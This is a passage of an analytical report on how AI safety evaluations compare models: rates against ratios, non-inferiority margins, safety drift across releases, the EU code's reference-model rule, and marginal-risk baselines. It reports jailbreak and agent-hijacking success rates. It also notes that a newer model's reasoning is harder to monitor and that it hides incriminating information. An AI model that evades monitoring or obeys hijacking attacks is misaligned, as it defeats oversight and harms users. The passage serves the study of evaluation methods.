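The rates behind such ratios are more informative. The table combines NIST's jailbreak result with figures from Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) and phishing figures from Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

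| Behaviour | DeepSeek | US models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to steal two-factor login codes after a hijacking attempt | 37% | 4% | 9.3 | 33 points |
| Sending phishing emails after a hijacking attempt | 48% | 0% (leading model) | undefined | 48 points |
| Answering malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% | 8% | 11.8 | 86 points |
| Repeating misleading party narratives in English | 5% | 2–3% | 1.7–2.5 | 2–3 points |
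| Repeating misleading party narratives in Chinese | 12% | 2–3% | 4–6 | 9–10 points |

The rows cover different DeepSeek models, and the 12-fold figure is an average over several hijacking tasks. DeepSeek did worse in every row, so the direction of CAISI's finding is clear. But the ratios "12 times" and "four times" don't show that the security gaps were tens of percentage points while the gap on English narratives was two or three. They also don't show that the US models answered 8% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, which a bank or hospital might find unacceptable regardless of how DeepSeek did.

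### Ratios at low rates

Suppose attackers hijack a reference agent in 1 of 10,000 attempts and a second agent in 12 of 10,000. The second agent is "12 times more likely" to obey an attacker. The same is true of an agent hijacked in 96% of attempts when the reference agent's rate is 8%. The difference is 11 hijackings per 10,000 attempts in the first case and 8,800 in the second.

The ratio also depends on whether successful or resisted attacks are counted. In the first pair, attacks succeed 12 times as often against the second agent. But the agents resist 99.99% and 99.88% of attacks, so the first is only 1.001 times as likely to resist one. The difference is 0.11 percentage points by either count. Both ratios are accurate, but a critic of the second agent would quote the 12, and its developer would quote the resistance rates.

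Ratios are also unstable when the reference rarely fails. One more hijacking of the first agent would cut the ratio from 12 to 6. With one hijacking observed, the agent's true rate could plausibly be between about 0.03 and 5.6 per 10,000, so even if the other agent's rate were known exactly, the true ratio could be anything from about 2 to more than 400. With no hijackings, as in the phishing row, the ratio is undefined.

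At high rates the opposite happens. If the reference fails half the time, no system can be more than twice as bad.

A small difference can still be harmful. If attackers make a billion attempts, an extra 0.11 percentage points means 1.1 million more hijackings. The reader needs both rates, and some idea of how often people will use the system and how serious each failure would be.

AILuminate's grades have the same weakness. If the reference system's violation rate is 0.12%, a system with a rate of 0.36% gets a Poor. If the reference rate is 10%, a system at 14% gets a Good, although it breaks the standard almost 39 times as often as the system graded Poor.

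### Which reference, and in what configuration

CAISI's later reports show more of the underlying results. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that publicly available attacks never hijacked this Chinese open-weight model, even though CAISI chose the most effective of 31 attacks for each scenario. No model could score better on that test. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones.

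Its other results were just as uneven, which a single ratio would have hidden. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did.

The comparison also depends on how the models were set up. CAISI tested the US models with their developers' extra safeguards on, including specialised filters where the developer had configured them, but ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights with no extra safeguards. This is a fair comparison for a company that plans to host GLM-5.2 itself, but it is less informative about Z.ai's own service, where CAISI notes that results might differ.

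NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) explains how CAISI chose the reference model for its cost comparison. CAISI excluded US models that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek's or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. It would probably have looked like a much better bargain against an expensive US model. A stated selection rule lets readers check whether the choice of reference skewed the result, and evaluators could state one for safety references too.

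The choice of tests can matter as much as the choice of reference system. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, its V4 Pro model roughly matched US models that were about two months old. It was about eight months behind on the benchmarks CAISI had settled on before seeing the results.

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for unnamed leading US models. A low score is reassuring because the test measures a dangerous ability, but a model well behind the leaders may still be able to do serious damage. The next US release could also widen the gap without making Kimi K3 any less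 dangerous.

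## Requiring a new system to be no worse than the one before it

A developer can also use its own previous model as the reference, and release the new model only if it is no worse. No test can show that two violation rates are exactly equal, so the developer must decide how much worse still counts as "no worse". This allowance is called the margin, and a test of whether the new model stays within it is a non-inferiority test. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a new treatment, perhaps a cheaper one, works about as well as the standard one.

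### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Let v(old) and v(new) be the two models' violation rates and m the margin. The test compares two hypotheses:

Null hypothesis: v(new) − v(old) ≥ m

Alternative: v(new) − v(old) < m

The new model passes only if the data rule out the null hypothesis. In practice, the upper end of a confidence interval for the difference must be below m.

Suppose the old model breaks the standard on 5 of 500 prompts and the new one on 10 of 500. The measured rate has doubled, but luck could easily produce a gap of five, so the developer can truthfully report "no significant difference". But the new model fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of half a percentage point, because its true rate could plausibly be as much as 2.3 points above the old model's.

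The two rules create opposite incentives about how much to test. If a model passes whenever no significant harm is found, a developer can pass more easily by testing less, because a smaller test makes a significant difference harder to find. In a non-inferiority test, a small sample gives a wide confidence interval, so the model fails.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compared the rules in simulations. In one simulation, an update affected 32 groups of 512 test items each, where a group might be a language or a type of customer. Quality in one group fell by 0.022, slightly more than the permitted 0.02. The search for significant harm let this update through in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for the non-inferiority test. Even with a single group, the search for harm let it through in 92.7% of trials. Its error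 rate rose with the number of groups because it required stronger evidence from each one to avoid false alarms. One release this far over the limit would do little damage, but the search for harm would let nearly every such release through.

### The size of the test and the choice of margin

Non-inferiority tests need a lot of data. If two models are equally safe, with violation rate v, and the evaluator tests them on separate prompts, each model needs about

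n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2v(1 − v) / m²

prompts. The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a model that is worse by exactly the margin to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an equally safe model an 80% chance of passing. With a violation rate of 1% and a margin of 0.1 points, n is about 122,000, or ten times the size of AILuminate's official English test. With 12,000 prompts, the margin would have to be about 0.32 points, so the developer could only rule out an increase of roughly a third.

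Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed. If their verdicts differ on only 0.5% of prompts, about 31,000 prompts are enough. Zhang and colleagues also give a formula that assumes only the range of the scores, but it would require 18 million. They tried to certify upgrades of a small network that reads handwritten digits, using 35 to 37 test images per digit. Every proposed upgrade failed certification, including those that were more accurate on average than the old network.

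Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed, which gives developers a reason to choose a wide margin. Drug regulators try to prevent this by asking for a margin that preserves part of the standard drug's benefit, typically at least half, and allows only a clinically acceptable loss. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins in 174 trials. Assuming that 69% of new treatments were worse than the standard one before testing, they calculated a median probability of 56% that a treatment that passed was worse. The test filters out some bad treatments, but it is designed to accept small losses.

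A developer can also pass by diluting the test with easy prompts. If the old model breaks the standard on 4% of 1,000 hard prompts and the new one on 6%, the gap is two percentage points. Adding 9,000 prompts that neither model fails reduces the rates to 0.4% and 0.6%, so the new model passes if the allowed margin is half a point. Expressing the margin as a ratio would prevent this, because the new rate is 50% higher either way.

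Medical researchers call a similar problem a lack of assay sensitivity. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials, explains that a trial that can't tell an effective drug from an ineffective one may find no difference between them, which counts as success. Patients who switch groups can also hide a difference. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a treatment can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%. Testing two AI models behind the same safety filter could likewise hide a difference between them. An evaluator can check a test's sensitivity by including a model known to be unsafe, much as MLCommons included OLMo as a control.

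Finally, a developer can test many versions until one passes by chance. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the rule allowed. When the developer could release any candidate that passed, it released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the test's permitted error rate by the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%.

### Ten releases that all pass

Even with perfect measurement, a no-worse-than rule can allow a large decline in safety. Suppose the first model has a violation rate of 1.0%, and each new model may have a rate up to 10% higher than its predecessor's. If every release uses the full margin, the rate after ten releases is 1.0% × 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6%.

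| Release | Highest rate allowed, compared with the previous model | Highest rate allowed, compared with the first model |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1st update | 1.10% | 1.10% |
| 5th update | 1.61% | 1.10% |
| 10th update | 2.59% | 1.10% |
| 20th update | 6.73% | 1.10% |

Users of the tenth update receive about 26,000 harmful responses per million instead of 10,000, even though every release passed. The same change made in one step would fail, so a developer can get a large decline in safety approved by splitting it into small updates. This may happen unintentionally, for instance if the developer repeatedly makes its models a little cheaper to run.

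Medical researchers call this drift bio-creep. A slightly worse drug becomes the standard, the next trial compares a new drug with it, and so on. The evidence that this happens in medicine is mixed. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from 63 trials and found that the new treatments were slightly better on average. They concluded that a general decline was not imminent, but that regulators could still approve individual treatments that were worse.

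How far safety drifts from one system to the next depends on the updates developers submit. If most updates improve safety, occasional losses within the margin do little harm, but the rule doesn't require any improvement.

### Which approval rules stop the drift

Software is much easier to update than a drug, so in 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting makers of medical AI agree on a procedure in advance and then update their products without a new review each time. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated six such procedures for software that diagnoses a disease. An update counted as acceptable if it improved either sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software detects) or specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) and worsened the other by no more than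 five percentage points.

In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Each update looked acceptable compared with the model before it, but after two updates both measures had fallen. In another simulation, the proposed models first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows average sensitivity at the end of 50 runs.

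| Policy | What an update has to pass | Steady decline | Rise, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing | – | 71.1% |
| Reset | Comparison with the latest approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | Comparison with the first model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Comparison with every approved model, with a limit on expected errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |
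| BABR | As BAC, but proven improvements earn a higher limit | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Reset is the ordinary rule that a new system must be no worse than the one before it. In the simulation of steady decline, sensitivity fell by about seven points under this rule, and specificity fell by a similar amount. Reset gave the best result in the other simulation, so a developer with a good record under this rule may never have tested it against a steady decline.

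Baseline, which compared every update with the first model, prevented most of the decline. But once the software had improved well beyond the first model, Baseline accepted updates that undid much of that improvement.

BAC and BABR avoided both problems. BAC, short for "bad approval count", compares each update with all the models approved so far, so the software can't fall below the best of them by more than the margin unless a test gives a wrong result. It also makes each test strict enough to keep the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive periods at or below 0.2. BABR relaxes this limit when a new model proves better than the previous benchmark. A company can't get the extra allowance by switching back and forth between two equally good models, because neither would prove better than the other.

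The stricter policies are slower to accept good updates. When every proposed model was four points better than the last approved one, sensitivity averaged 75.3% under BAC and 77.1% under Reset over the whole run. The stricter policies also depend on stable conditions. In a simulation where the models' relative performance kept changing, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while keeping the original model would have given 77.3%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem and notes that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data distribution stays the same. Chatbots rarely meet this condition, since users find new uses for them and attackers find new jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

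### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains a no-worse-than rule. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, covers models that could pose risks to society as a whole, such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. A signatory has fewer duties if it shows, separately for each risk, that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model".

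A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it.
2. The signatory knows enough about it. The code assumes this for the signatory's own models. For another company's model, the signatory needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters.
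3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A model from before July 2025 can therefore serve as a reference without ever having had the full assessment.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant "light-weight benchmarks", within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
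3. No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for uncertainty. This margin makes the test stricter, unlike the margin in a non-inferiority test, which makes it more lenient. But the code gives no figure for the safety margin or a negligible error, and no minimum number of test items, so two signatories with the same results could reach different conclusions.

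A signatory whose model qualifies doesn't have to arrange tests by independent external evaluators before release, give such evaluators free access afterwards or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the signatory has identified, the signatory also doesn't have to update that report at least every six months. If all of its models qualify, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety framework either. It still has to report to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions. The AI Office can check the claim, but the exemptions remove much of what outsiders would need to challenge it.

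This rule allows drift only if a model that qualified as similarly safe can become the next reference. Suppose model A has had the full assessment, and B qualifies by comparison with A. The code doesn't expressly forbid using B as the reference for model C. But a reference model must have completed the full process, and the code elsewhere describes similarly safe models as exempt from parts of it. On this reading, C has to be compared with A unless B's developer first completes the parts it skipped.

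A developer could reply that the process itself allows the exemption from external testing, so B completed the process as required. If the AI Office accepted this argument, each generation could add another "minor" gain in capability, and the drift would return. The stricter reading fits the text better, since signatories have to interpret the code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing risk. The AI Office could settle this by requiring developers to compare each new model with a fully assessed one.

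Under the code, if a model loses its status as a safe reference, the signatory has six months to find another or carry out the duties it had skipped.

### Comparisons with the previous model in system cards

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, throughout. OpenAI reports that Astra performed "on par with or better than" Sol on a set of difficult conversations drawn from real use. Astra generally improved on requests that combine text and images, and OpenAI describes a decline in the hate category as "not statistically significant". Here OpenAI is applying the weaker rule from the start of this section, and without a margin, the result doesn't show that Astra was no worse on hate.

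Other results are clearer. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, the attacks behind agent hijacking, compared with 96.23% for Sol. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI also reports in *Path to Astra* that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of those requests, and its failures may matter more. It is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model can therefore refuse more often than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. (OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, so the failure rate for actual users should be lower.)

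The choice of test items can also favour the newer model. OpenAI built its difficult conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and created its fixed set of jailbreaks by attacking past models. Sol was bound to look weak on attacks designed to defeat models like it. OpenAI acknowledges this, and half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training. But adding new attacks designed to defeat Astra would make the comparison fairer.

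OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's and that Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information, which complicates its other findings. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The same result would occur if both models misbehaved equally often but monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's. Weaker monitoring is probably not the whole explanation, because OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and its other alignment tests also favour Astra. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless calls fewer visible attempts and better hiding "exactly the scary combination".

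Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) gives its automated safety results only as changes from an earlier model, such as +0.11% for safety in multiple languages and −0.33% for safety with images. Even if readers knew that the second figure meant a violation rate had fallen by 0.33 percentage points, they couldn't tell whether it had fallen from 0.5% to 0.17% or from 20.33% to 20%.

Readers can't check for drift by comparing several cards, either. Google and OpenAI both warn that scores in different cards are not directly comparable, because the companies keep changing their tests and graders. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in AI judges that score essays, and every one made the judge noticeably harsher or more lenient, with no consistent direction. Retesting the previous model with the new grader, as OpenAI does, makes each comparison fairer but covers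 only one release at a time. To know whether the latest model is safer than the one from five releases ago, a reader needs a test that covers both.

### The case for comparing with what came before

If a developer will keep its old model in service, withholding a new one doesn't remove the old model's risks. The developer is choosing between the two, so comparing them addresses the decision directly. Zhang and colleagues add that the old model is a useful fallback if the developer can't show that the new one is safe enough.

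Railway engineers applied the same idea long before chatbots existed. Under the principle of GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new rail system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes it as one way of deciding how much risk to accept. Engineers who use it don't have to agree on an acceptable number of deaths, and they can start from a level of safety that passengers already accept. Railways also have decades of accident records for comparison, while an AI model's predecessor may have been in use for only a few months.

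The word "globally" allows a new system to be worse in one respect if it makes up for this in another. Suppose an AI model's violations on a fixed test rise from 5 to 20 for weapons and fall from 100 to 60 for privacy. The total falls from 105 to 80, so the model would pass if every violation counted equally. Under Zhang and colleagues' method, it would fail if the increase for weapons exceeded that category's margin. Their approach suits AI better when the harms differ greatly in severity.

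Sometimes nobody knows how safe either system is. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare an AI system with the process it would replace when the correct answers are unknowable, delayed, too expensive to obtain or withheld. In its example, an organisation has two people score each funding application from 1 to 5, and a third steps in if the scores are too far apart. The organisation wants to replace one of the reviewers with an AI model but has no record of which past decisions were right.

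MARIA offers three kinds of evidence. Predictability covers whether a system gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the input. Capability covers benchmark results, speed and cost. Interaction dominance comes from games between the systems, such as trying to persuade each other. One system beats another if it is no worse on any measure the evaluator selected and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the evaluator must call the systems incomparable and say which further tests could settle the comparison, which is more cautious than averaging the results.

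An evaluator can still game the comparison by leaving out the measure on which the new system would lose. The measures are also only loosely connected to safety. Chen and colleagues treat high capability as a sign of possible harm as well as of good performance, so a higher capability score is hard to interpret. Their case study covers only the preparation and comparison stages, not the later checks on whether the measures are reliable.

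MARIA's main assumption is that the existing process carries a tolerable level of risk. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that organisations often accept a process only because it has caused no major failure or because nothing better was available. If the human reviewers have been approving fraudulent applications for years, an AI model that approves the same applications more consistently would compare favourably with them.

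## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Using a no-worse-than rule means assuming that the old system was safe enough. Arguing from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, doesn't require that assumption, so a developer can admit that the baseline is dangerous and still defend a release that adds little to the danger.

Marginal risk became prominent in AI policy through the dispute over open models, whose weights anyone can download. An early policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises, proposed measuring their risk against closed models or older technologies. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this into a method. They point out that an open model can give accurate information about pandemic viruses, but so can the internet, and that researchers who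 make different assumptions about what is already available online will reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The method proposed by Kapoor and colleagues has six steps: name the threat and the likely attackers, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily defences could adapt, and state the uncertainties. They applied it to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for finding software flaws, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models let people without Photoshop skills produce such images of anyone. The judgment about software flaws was based on the models of early 2024 and would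 need redoing for today's.

### The argument and its premises

The argument for counting only marginal risk runs like this:

1. A developer should judge a release by what it changes.
2. What it changes is the difference between the world with the release and the world without it.
3. Risk that would exist anyway is therefore no reason against the release.

Judging a release by its marginal risk favours the developer most when one model can substitute for another. A criminal needs only one model to write phishing emails, so a second model of equal skill adds little risk. Accidents are different because each careless developer can cause a separate one. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on LessWrong, compares AI developers to a biology lab whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Suppose nine other labs are equally careless. The monthly chance of a pandemic is 9.56%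 with this lab and 8.65% without it. The lab still adds about 0.9 percentage points, nearly as much as if it were the only one, so marginal reasoning, done properly, does not excuse it.

Marginal risk gives developers an excuse when the total risk is very high. One commenter on the post assumed that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reply gave the example of three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it to 96%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore 3.2 percentage points, 31 times lower than the total, even though each has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

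The weakest premise is that the "world without the release" is fixed. Other developers are part of that world, and they may be reasoning in the same way. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models ready, and each expects the other to release. Each calculates a marginal risk of about zero, both release, and both predictions come true. If both had waited, the risk would not have arisen. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that if companies count the risk from their competitors' expected models, each may behave recklessly because it thinks the others will.

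*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* nevertheless prefers marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, as long as the developer states the increase in absolute terms. The same percentage rise means many more deaths when the cause of death is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks. Subtracting a baseline achieves little for dangers that AI creates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates each risk first without language models and then with them, but notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline.

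The best defence of marginal risk is practical. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on context for anyone to estimate a model's absolute risk reliably, but that a comparison may still be possible. This is the argument about shared error again, and it has the same limit, in that a developer can be confident that its model adds little risk without knowing whether the total is acceptable. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not a complete guide to release decisions, partly because it doesn't weigh benefits and can't cover risks that nobody has thought of.

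### Five small steps, measured two ways

"The world without the release" can mean a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, or a world that lacks only this model but has the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen (2025) call these the pre-AI and post-AI baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*.

Suppose the yearly chance of a large biological attack was 1.0% in 2023, and developers accept any release that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points. Five companies then each release a model that adds exactly 0.2 points.

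| Release | Yearly chance afterwards | Added to post-AI baseline | Added to pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 2nd | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 3rd | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 4th | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 5th | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 points |

All five models pass against the post-AI baseline, even though the chance of an attack doubles. Only the first passes against the pre-AI baseline. Risk rises gradually, as it can under a no-worse-than rule, but here no single company has to cause the whole increase, and each can truthfully report that its own contribution was small.

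If companies instead accept a 20% increase over the current level with each release, the increases compound, and the chance reaches about 2.5% after five releases and 6.2% after ten. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth in total risk when developers use existing models as the baseline.

One careless company can also raise the baseline for everyone. If a sixth company ignores the rule and increases the chance from 2% to 5%, a seventh can release an equally dangerous model and accurately report a marginal risk close to zero, assuming attackers would use either one.

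The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls the gradual version "risk creep". This admission carries some weight because these companies' releases would cause it. But the Forum doesn't recommend a fixed baseline either. It argues that a standard frozen in 2023 could hold back a careful developer while others continue with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if laboratory equipment gets cheaper, attacks may become more likely even if no company releases another model.

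Both objections have some merit. In the table, stopping the fifth company would lower the yearly chance only from 2.0% to 1.8%, and the company could fairly ask why it should be held back because of the other four releases. This supports using the post-AI figure to decide what one company should do, but the pre-AI figure is still needed because no post-AI figure in the table shows that the risk has doubled. Alaga and Chen ask developers to say which baseline they use and to prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

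Developers have not settled on a single baseline for marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists comparisons with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. Two statements that a model "adds little risk" may therefore rely on different baselines.

### Dates written into danger thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, specifies a date for one of its baselines. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would "otherwise" require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote gives, as an example of "otherwise," a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

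The footnote fixes the baseline, so the threshold works much like an absolute one. Without it, a developer could argue that last year's model already did the specialist's job, so this year's replaces nobody. The baseline includes any help that the best models of 2023, such as GPT-4, already gave, so it differs slightly from a world without AI.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks a danger only if the harm is "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause it in the same way without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Meta uses the phrase differently. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it asks whether a model enables outcomes that people couldn't achieve with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. A model that merely matched a dangerous rival could therefore be "net new" under OpenAI's definition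 but not under Meta's. Microsoft also compares its models with what is currently available, including open-weight models.

A company with a dated threshold can still use marginal risk later in its reasoning, and Anthropic allows itself to do so with conditions. These apply if it finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high absolute risk, and it defends going ahead partly by citing the risks other systems "unavoidably" pose. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison mattered, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. If the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small.

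These rules make the argument visible, which is most of what Alaga and Chen ask for. They don't test it. Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether other companies' risks are unavoidable, and the second judgement is the premise that fails when every company makes it. (Clauses that let a company weaken its safeguards because of a rival are a separate matter.)

### The release of gpt-oss

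OpenAI relied partly on a post-AI baseline when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the tests. Because anyone can retrain an open-weight model, OpenAI's researchers first trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger level. The retrained model was also at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. Both results contributed to the decision to release.

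The comparison with open models, unlike the comparison with o3, depended on what other companies had released. If a rival had published a more dangerous open model a month earlier, gpt-oss would have added less to the baseline without being any safer.

Open releases also move the baseline permanently because, as Kapoor and colleagues note, a developer can't recall the copies. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* accepts that comparing a new model with others already available can help in judging a particular release, but it warns of a "slippery slope" if each open-weight release depends on a comparison with the previous one. OpenAI partly guarded against this, at least for one release, by using o3 as a second reference.

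### Double the rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has the most difficult baseline of all, because the reference is a trend. The worry is that AI systems could speed up the development of better AI systems, until new dangers arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic defines the acceleration by two conditions:

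1. AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the normal rate. "Normal" means both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.
2. Automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, and the trend looks likely to lead to further acceleration.

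Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, the effective scale of AI training grows 9-fold in a normal year, because computing power and efficiency each triple. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Growing 18-fold in a year would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

Anthropic has rewritten this threshold twice since February 2026. Version 3.0 described it as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Readers couldn't tell whether this meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress. The July version also covers the case where progress stays constant but would have slowed without AI. The table shows progress in normal years per calendar year.

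| Case | Without AI's help | With AI's help | AI multiplies progress by | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 | Not met |
| AI doubles progress | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Met, if likely to accelerate further |
| More computing power doubles progress | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Not met |

A strict marginal measure would count the top row, where AI makes the largest proportional difference, but Anthropic's threshold does not. Anthropic excludes it because the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and if the slowdown from other causes continues to cancel AI's contribution, progress will most likely continue at the same steady pace.

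This is reasonable for speed, since people have as much time to react as they had before. It is less reassuring about control, because AI supplies 60% of the progress in the top row, so the company already depends heavily on AI systems to build their successors. The slowdown may also be temporary. If a chip shortage caused it and the shortage ends, progress could jump within months, even though the company had correctly reported that the threshold was not met.

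The reference can be gamed too. Suppose progress ran at 1.0 for years and then at 1.5 for three generations of models, while researchers were starting to use AI tools. If Anthropic decides that the tools' contribution was not yet "significant", the faster period becomes the reference, and the threshold rises from 2.0 to 3.0. Nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without the tools, so the decision would be hard for an outsider to dispute. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

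### What uplift trials have found

Evaluators can observe people working on weapons tasks without AI, but they can't do the same for AI research. In the most rigorous uplift studies, researchers randomly assign people to work with AI or to a control group without it.

The effect can be large on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

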